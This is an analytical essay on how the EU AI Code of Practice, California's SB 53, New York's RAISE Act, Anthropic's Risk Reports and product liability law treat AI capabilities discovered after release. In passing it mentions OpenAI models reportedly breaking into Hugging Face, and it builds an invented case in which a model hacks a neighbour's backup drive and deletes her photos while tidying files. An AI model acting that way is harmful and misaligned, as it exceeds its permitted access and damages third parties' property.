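Regulators can discourage vagueness by specifying what a developer must write down before releasing a model. Existing rules mostly require developers to describe their tests and justify their decisions. Only the EU's code of practice also requires something close to a forecast, and developers can keep most of it confidential.

### The EU's Code of Practice

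Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as biological attacks or major cyberattacks. They can show compliance by following a code prepared by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code was published on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

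Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires two main documents. A Framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. A Model Report does the same for a particular model, and the developer must normally give it to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

In its Framework, the developer divides each main risk into tiers. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and defined by capabilities, with at least one that the model hasn't reached. Measure 1.1 then requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must approve the Framework at least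 two weeks before the model goes on the market.

This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a registered prediction. In an invented example, a developer estimates in January that it has a 10% chance of passing its current cyber tier by the end of June and a 35% chance by the end of December. If it trains a model above that tier in May, its forecast gave no more than a 10% chance of this happening so soon. If the developer had written only "six to thirty months", the result would still be earlier than forecast, but nobody could tell how unlikely the developer had thought it was. It would be worse for the developer if an outsider showed in February that a model it already sells is above the tier, because its forecast assumed that it had no such model yet.

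The forecast has limits as a baseline. It covers the company's next tier, whereas most disputes about unexpected capabilities concern how much people can get out of an existing model. The developer also partly controls the outcome, since it can postpone a training run or change its tiers, although it must record how and why it made any change to the Framework, with a date and version number.

The requirements for estimating risk are looser. Under Measure 3.4, a developer must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it can do so in words. The measure's examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely" paired with "impact: high". "Unlikely" could mean 1% or 30%, so it would be hard to contradict with later evidence. These estimates also concern harm, which depends on safeguards as well as ability. Measure 7.3 helps separate the two by requiring the Model Report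 to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

### The safety margin

Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, the developer has to add a safety margin for what its assessment may have missed. Measure 4.1 gives under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as examples of what to consider. A developer that has repeatedly underestimated its models should therefore use a larger margin next time.

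Suppose a cyber tier starts at 60% on some test, and the developer's new model scores 45%. Outsiders eventually beat the developer's own scores for its last four models by 6, 9, 12 and 21 points (again, invented figures). Adding the average gain of 12 points gives 57%, below the tier, while adding the largest gain gives 66%, above it. The Code doesn't specify which to use, but the developer must give details of its margin in the Model Report. A margin of 12 points shows how much improvement the developer has allowed for, which a lower bound alone doesn't.

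To set a margin this way, a developer needs a record of its past errors. Few seem to publish one, and OpenAI didn't say in the GPT-5.5 card how its forecasts for GPT-5.4 had turned out. Numerical margins are also hard to justify. Anthropic's first safety policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for models trained at a larger scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A regulator that demanded an exact margin today might well receive a guess presented as a precise number.

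### Tracing a later finding

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in the Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined".

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model in March and argues that its cyber risk is acceptable because the model failed all thirty attempts at a simulated network attack. The developer writes that this argument would fail if anyone got the model to complete the attack with a publicly available harness. In June, a university team publishes a new harness, and the model completes the attack in four of ten attempts with it.

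1. The developer checks the finding against its list of conditions and sees that one has come true. Measure 7.6 gives this as an example of grounds for an update.
2. It considers whether the finding materially undermines its argument. Here it clearly does. If the developer had relied on its safeguards instead, and the team had tested a version without them, the argument might have survived.
3. It repeats the full risk assessment and decides whether the risk is still acceptable.
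4. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.
5. It revises the Model Report, explains the changes in a dated log, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

The five days start only once the company has approved the update. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the work before that, so the June finding might not appear in the report until August or later. But if the developer changes the model itself, it must finish the update before putting the change on the market.

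The developer would still have to update the report if it had not listed the condition, because the finding suggests that its assessment was materially inaccurate. The list is more useful for judging what the developer had foreseen. A listed condition shows that the developer had considered the possibility, but not how likely it thought that outcome was. If an unlisted finding overturns the argument, the developer either missed the possibility or left it out, and both are worth investigating.

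A developer could try to cover everything with a condition such as "new evidence that the model is more capable than we believed". This is equivalent to "Infections" on a drug company's list. The Code has no explicit rule against such entries, so it would be up to the AI Office to reject them.

Even so, these requirements fill some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in system cards. The Model Report must also describe how the developer elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage, which would make a score of zero stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability than a zero from a weak harness.

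The report used as the baseline can change between a model's release and the discovery of a capability. A developer must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, even if nobody has found anything alarming. It can also ask independent evaluators to hold back a finding for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, which gives it enough time to revise the report before the finding is published. The dated log would at least let the AI Office see that the developer revised the report after the evaluators warned it.

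### What the public can see

The AI Office gets the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim version without delay, including the justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail. The most useful part of the baseline should therefore exist by the time the model is released.

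The public may never see the conditions under which a developer says its argument would fail. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must give high-level results and describe the safeguards, but it need not include those conditions. A university team that refutes a developer's argument may therefore not know that the developer had listed that result as a reason to reconsider.

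Some secrecy is defensible, because a list of what would defeat a company's safety argument might help an attacker decide where to start. That reason is much weaker once a finding is public, so the AI Office could then ask the developer to publish the matching condition or acknowledge that there wasn't one.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. A company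 that rewrote a threshold in this framework, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in its voluntary policy, would have to publish its reasons.

The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must include summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. The law therefore guarantees a public, dated document, which Grok 3 did not have. But it doesn't require the company to give a forecast or a probability, or to state what would change its mind.

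A developer doesn't have to revise its report or write a new one when researchers discover a new ability in an unchanged model. A "substantially modified" model does need a new report, and the developer's framework must describe how it decides what counts as substantial.

The law's ban on false statements may do more to make developers careful about what they write. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company writes that its model can't give expert-level help with biological weapons, and a later trial shows that it can. If the company had run competent tests that all supported its statement, it probably hasn't broken the law. If one of its own teams had already got such help from the model, the company would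 find it hard to claim the exception. Investigators would need the company's internal records to tell these cases apart.

The word "misleading" can also apply to claims that are literally true. For example, a company might report that its model failed all thirty attempts at a devastating cyberattack, without mentioning that it succeeded in twelve of thirty with a better harness. Every number in the card would be correct, but most readers would end up believing something false.

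The ban is narrow, however. "Catastrophic risk" covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a loss of control over the model. The ban wouldn't normally cover a false claim about an ordinary coding test. The statute also doesn't address whether a company must take down a card that was reasonable when published but later proved wrong. Repeating the claim in the next card would be riskier, because the company would then know it was false.

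Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This record resembles a sealed forecast, but the company holds it and it may not contain a forecast.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

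New York's documentation rules are almost the same as California's, including the good-faith exception. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is worded slightly more strictly. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" every two years, which mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

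Legislators in both states wrote that reporting should be "standardized" and "objective", but neither law prescribes a test, a scale or a format. Each developer sets its own thresholds, so two companies could both report that their models are below "High" and mean different things.

New York could fix this without passing another law. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could, for instance, require every large developer to publish which findings would change its conclusions. It is unknown whether the office will add any such requirement.

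### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it must also analyse that model separately.

The reports may lag behind releases. The second came out on 14 August 2026 but covers events only up to 15 July, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, so that model's system card remains the better baseline.

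Anthropic says on its page about the policy that the reports "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require numbers. In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unless Anthropic attaches probabilities to those words, readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

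Another revision corrected an earlier rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for eleven months on contractors' conversations, and that Anthropic downgraded its February rating as a result. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes this as a retroactive change to the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment rating could have been right in February and out of date by August, whereas the weapons rating was based on a mistaken belief about safeguards. Neither revision shows that a model was more capable than Anthropic had thought. A useful record of changes would therefore show whether each change reflects a new fact or an old one the company had missed, and whether it concerns capabilities or safeguards.

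The policy requires each report to review the previous one, but only for changes in safeguards, certain decisions about internal models, and changed or missed safety goals. It doesn't require Anthropic to compare its earlier risk estimates with what happened. This omission is strange, since Anthropic already has to review the old report and could easily check those estimates at the same time.

The policy's threshold for automated research depends on what Anthropic expected. A model can cross it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without much help from AI, and if Anthropic finds it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

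To apply this test, Anthropic needs an estimate of normal progress, but the policy doesn't require it to publish one in advance. The choice of estimate could decide the result, since Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up for Mythos Preview ranged from below a doubling to above it. The choice didn't matter in that case because Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains it could identify.

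Outside reviewers can test a report's reasoning before later findings confirm or contradict it. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and judged that it didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The policy requires such a review only if a report covers models above the automated research threshold and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. Mowshowitz reports that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report, and thinks it should ask for one next time.

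### Which rule gives the best baseline?

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are numbers required? | Not for risk estimates, but tiers must be measurable and timelines estimated | No | No | No |
| Must the developer state what would overturn its conclusion? | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | No | No | No |
| Who can read it? | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
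| When must the developer revise it? | When its justification is materially undermined, and normally every six months for its most capable models | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Same as SB 53 | New report every three to six months, plus some extra analyses |

The EU Code gives the best baseline to officials who can read the whole file. For everyone else, the American laws may be more useful because they guarantee a public document, though they require less in it. Anthropic's reports are public and frequent, but they depend on a policy that the company can rewrite and has rewritten several times this year.

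None of the four requires a developer to estimate how likely someone is to find a particular capability. The EU's list of conditions would need only a small addition to include such estimates. A developer that writes that its argument would fail if someone completed the simulated attack could add that it sees a 15% chance of this within a year. The AI Office could score that estimate a year later, along with the developer's others.

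## Product liability and what could have been known at release

If a model harms someone, a court may have to decide whether anybody could have discovered the danger, whatever the developer wrote in its reports. Under EU product liability law, a producer must pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the producer was careful. The development-risks defence exempts a producer from this strict liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

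In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to the thalidomide scandal. A German company began selling the drug in 1957, doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies had malformations as a result. European lawmakers later disagreed about who should pay for dangers that science could not yet detect. A 1976 draft law would have made producers pay, but in 1979 the European Parliament proposed that they should not. A 1985 compromise gave producers the defence but let each country abolish it.

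*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and keeps its defence for producers who prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered".

### What the new directive changes

| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | The text did not mention it, and lawyers disagreed | Yes, including AI systems |
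| When must the defect have been undiscoverable? | When the producer put the product into circulation | At release, or while the product was under the manufacturer's control |
| Can a country exclude the defence? | Yes | It can keep existing exclusions, but new ones must meet strict conditions |
| Can the victim see the producer's records? | National rules decided this | Yes, if the claim is plausible, within limits |

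A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, so its control may last until it withdraws the model.

The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The directive as first published applied the new rules to products launched after that date and the old rules to products launched before it, so neither covered products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

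GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were released too early for the new rules to apply, unless their developers substantially modify them later, since a substantially modified product counts as a new one. If no other safety rule sets a threshold, a change is substantial when it increases or alters the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. As in the drug regulators' method, how the law treats later events depends partly on a document written before release. This also gives developers a reason to list as many possible changes as they can in that assessment.

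Countries can still remove the defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products. Izquierdo Grau lists narrower exclusions for medicines and food in Spain, and for blood products and pharmaceuticals in France and Germany. A country that wants to keep such a rule must notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for putting the new directive into national law.

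New exclusions of the defence must cover only specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A government could try to introduce one for AI systems. The outcome of a claim might then depend on which country's law applied, as Izquierdo Grau feared when he analysed an earlier draft.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under Britain's 1987 version of the defence, a producer could escape liability if the state of knowledge was not such that a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this replaced strict liability with a test of whether the producer had been as careful as others in its industry.

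Before considering the British wording, the court explained what the European defence required. An industry's usual practices don't matter, because the test refers to all scientific and technical knowledge, including the most advanced. What the producer actually knew doesn't matter either, because the law presumes it was informed of that knowledge. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

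The Commission still lost, because it had not shown that British courts would apply the wording incorrectly. BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a legal research institute's summary, says the Commission would have been wiser to wait for a British court to apply the Act.

The judges left national courts to decide what "accessible" means. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised them, had compared two similar studies, one published in English in an international journal by an American university researcher, and the other published in Chinese by an academic in Manchuria, in a local journal that nobody outside the region reads. He said a European producer could reasonably be expected to know about the first study but not the second.

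Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has made it harder to plead ignorance. The Manchurian article might count as accessible today if it were online. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to that article may be an unpublished technique that another company uses internally. A public paper describing a better harness would be accessible even if nobody at the developer had read it.

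Tesauro also thought that an isolated expert opinion could defeat the defence if it was accessible. This test is much stricter than asking what the field expected. If most specialists thought a capability very unlikely but one had published good reasons to expect it, a court that followed Tesauro could find the risk foreseeable.

The test is harder to apply when the developer knows more than everyone else. If its staff discover a dangerous ability and keep it secret, the developer might argue that its own knowledge is irrelevant because the test depends on objective knowledge accessible to producers. A court would probably reject this argument, since a company that has found a defect can hardly prove that nobody could have found it.

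### Known risks that nobody can detect

Britain's High Court of Justice applied the defence in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1988. They did not accuse the blood services of negligence. Both sides argued almost entirely from the wording of the European directive rather than the British Act.

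According to Litigation Letter, a legal newsletter, everyone agreed that the blood services had known throughout that some blood carried the virus, but had difficulty telling which. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, a law firm's summary, explains that the judge considered that difficulty irrelevant to the defence. Once a producer knows of a risk, it cannot rely on being unable to find the defect in a particular item. The claimants won. The English judgment doesn't bind courts in EU countries, but it is one of the fullest discussions of the defence.

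The reasoning applies well to an AI model's propensities. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI forecast that about 23 of every 100,000 replies would contain disallowed content about violent wrongdoing, without knowing which ones. If one of those replies led to an injury and a court found the model defective, OpenAI could hardly argue that the risk had been undiscoverable.

This reasoning is harder to apply to capabilities because every copy of a model has the same ones, so no single copy is like an infected bag in an otherwise clean supply. A claimant might reply that each model, rather than each copy, is like a bag of blood. On this argument, developers release each model at their own risk because they know that some models turn out to have dangerous abilities that tests missed, but can't tell beforehand which ones.

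Izquierdo Grau similarly argues that unpredictable behaviour is a risk of any product containing AI, so producers cannot call it unknown. The new directive's preamble gives this view some support. The European Union explains there that manufacturers who design a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" stay liable for the harm.

However, the preamble helps courts interpret the directive but does not override its articles, one of which still contains the defence. The passage also mainly concerns products that learn after release. If a model has not changed since release, any ability someone later finds in it was already there, so the model did not "develop" it in the ordinary sense.

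Izquierdo Grau's argument also seems to prove too much. Drug companies have always known that a new drug may have an undiscovered side effect. If such general knowledge ruled out the defence, the defence would never have protected any of them, although by his own account the law introduced it for them. The blood services, by contrast, knew about a particular virus and the disease it caused.

A court would therefore have to decide how specific the known risk must be. "AI may do unexpected things" is about as vague as "Infections" on a drug company's list, while "This model may be able to break into home networks" is much closer to the specific risk the blood services knew about.

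### Is an ability a defect?

The defence matters only if the product is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The first part of this test depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a victim's unusually high or low expectations don't matter.

An ability is usually not a defect under the directive. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, is useful to people who want to repair them. A false statement in a system card isn't a defective product either, because the directive does not treat information as a product. But a court must consider how the manufacturer presented the model, so a statement in the card that the model can't carry out attacks could raise the level of safety customers are entitled to expect.

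A claimant can more easily argue that a model is defective if it combines a dangerous ability with safeguards too weak for it. The developer would then have to prove that nobody could have discovered this combination. The developer might say that the safeguards looked adequate because nobody knew about the ability. The claimant might answer that people had been getting round similar safeguards for years, so relying on them was a known risk.

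A claim is harder to win when the harm involves criminal misuse. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse, such as a tired worker's mistakes with a machine. But one passage in the preamble limits foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer could argue that this excludes a customer's cyberattack because it is unlawful, even if it was predictable. If a court still found the model defective, the attacker's involvement would not reduce what the developer owed the victim.

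A model that attacks someone without being told to is easier to call defective, because the harm doesn't depend on a criminal misusing it. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under rules like the directive's, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not property used only for work, data used professionally, or purely financial losses. Much of the harm from a serious cyberattack would therefore fall outside it.

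### A claim under the new rules

No court can have applied the new directive yet, so this section uses an invented case to argue how it might work. A developer releases a model in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. The system card reports that the model failed all thirty attempts to break into a simulated home network. In April, a university team publishes a harness with which the model usually succeeds. In June, a man using this harness asks the model to find more space for his files. The model breaks into his neighbour's backup drive and deletes her family photographs to make room.

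1. The neighbour shows that she has suffered a loss the directive covers. Destroyed private data qualifies, but if she can restore the photographs from another copy at no cost, she has lost nothing that the developer must pay for.
2. She shows that the model was defective. This should not be too hard, because people are entitled to expect that a request to tidy up files won't end in a break-in.
3. She shows that the defect caused her loss. The developer can't reduce its liability by blaming the man who chose the harness. The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with the model.
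4. The developer tries to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

Under the 1985 rules, the developer would need to prove this only for January. Under the new rules, the relevant period can run until June, because the developer could still have updated the model. The university's paper made the danger easy to discover in April, so the developer would want the court to consider only January.

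The defence refers to knowledge at release *or* during the period of control, and a developer could read "or" as letting it choose which time counts. The neighbour could reply that the period of control is what counts, because one passage in the preamble explains the defence by referring only to that period, although another repeats the "or". Her reading makes more sense. The European Union extended manufacturers' responsibilities because they can keep changing digital products after release, and the developer's reading would turn that extension into another way to avoid liability.

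The answer might be different if the developer had let people download the model and run it themselves. The developer could still publish a safer version but couldn't make anyone install it, so it is debatable whether that amounts to control. If control ended in January, the April paper would not count. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

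If the model had gained its ability from an update in May, the developer would lose another possible defence. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist at release, but not if the defect comes from software under their control, including updates.

### Methods that nobody had tried

Now suppose the university team never published its paper, and the man was the first person to connect the model to this combination of tools. The success of the defence may then depend on what he needed to know to connect them.

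If he used a published method that nobody had tried on this model, the defence would probably fail, because the test is whether people *could* have discovered the defect. The developer's case is even harder because a court would be looking back from June, after someone had found the ability in an unchanged model using methods that existed in January. It would then be difficult to prove that knowledge in January didn't allow its discovery.

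The same applies if the developer ran too few trials. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, thirty attempts have a 74% chance of missing the ability, while 300 have only a 5% chance. Running 300 attempts costs more but requires no new knowledge. The European Court of Justice asked whether knowledge was accessible, and did not say that a producer could ignore it because using it was expensive. McFadyen and colleagues have publicly shown that larger computing budgets can reveal abilities that smaller ones miss, so a developer could hardly claim that nobody knew to try a larger budget.

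A method that someone invents after the model has left the developer's control should not count as knowable at release. A rival company's secret method probably should not count either. Services for hire are less clear. XBOW sells penetration testing, so its knowledge of how to get more out of GPT-5 was arguably accessible to any developer willing to pay, even though its system was private.

The hardest case is a new combination of familiar parts, as ARTEMIS arguably was. Courts could borrow patent law's test of whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time. The defect was discoverable if a skilled tester would have thought of the combination in January, but the developer would have a better case if finding it took real ingenuity.

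This leaves the defence quite narrow for newly found abilities. It would mainly protect developers when finding the ability required a real advance in testing. If they still controlled the model, the protection would last only until that advance became accessible.

### What a system card would prove

A system card would be evidence in such a case, but what it proved would depend on the kind of statement it contained:

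| The card contains | Probable effect on the defence |
|---|---|
| A report of the dangerous ability | The defence almost certainly fails |
| "We cannot rule out" that particular ability | The defence is weaker, because the developer had identified the risk |
| A general warning that scores are lower bounds | Little effect by itself, though it may show that better harnesses were foreseeable |
| Thorough tests that found nothing | Some help, but other people's knowledge also counts |
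| Nothing about the ability | Little effect, because the court asks what anyone could have discovered |

"Cannot rule out" is the most difficult of these. A claimant would compare the developer with the blood services, which knew of a danger and supplied the blood anyway. The developer would answer that the blood services knew the virus was present, while the developer knew only that its tests were inconclusive. This answer is somewhat persuasive, particularly if the developer says "cannot rule out" about every model.

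OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical cyber rating less than four weeks after writing that it could not rule one out. If a developer had released a model while such a rating was still uncertain and someone had been harmed, the later confirmation would have been strong evidence that the capability was discoverable with existing methods.

The neighbour in the invented case could seek evidence beyond the public card. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the model was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Disclosure might give her lawyers records of failed tests, internal warnings or the confidential Model Report that the developer gave the AI Office. If that report listed a new harness as something that would overturn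 its safety argument, the developer would find it hard to argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

A court can also presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The preamble to the EU's product liability directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. Claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works internally.

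These rules weaken some of the incentives to be vague. A developer can't protect itself by testing little, because it has to prove what could not have been discovered and would have little evidence. It also can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", in the words of the preamble. But a precise warning may still help a claimant more than silence would, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out. Omitting the warning would protect the developer less if a court could obtain internal documents that contained it.

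### State-of-the-art evidence in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so there is no single equivalent of the European defence. Manufacturers often present "state of the art" evidence about what was known or technically possible when they sold the product. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas*, a 1991 asbestos case about a failure to warn, California's Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to argue that the risk had been neither known nor knowable. New Jersey's highest court had rejected such an argument in a 1982 asbestos case, but it limited that ruling two years later in a case against a drug company.

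The Californian test is based on the best scientific knowledge generally recognised at the time. A single published warning about a model might therefore defeat the defence in Europe but not be enough in California. In Europe, the producer has to prove that the risk was undiscoverable, whereas in California the claimant normally has to show that it was known or knowable. A system card that describes the risk would help the claimant show this.

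American courts are still deciding when AI counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The judge treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, a claim that a model could carry out an attack might qualify as a product claim, while a claim that it explained how to carry one out might not.
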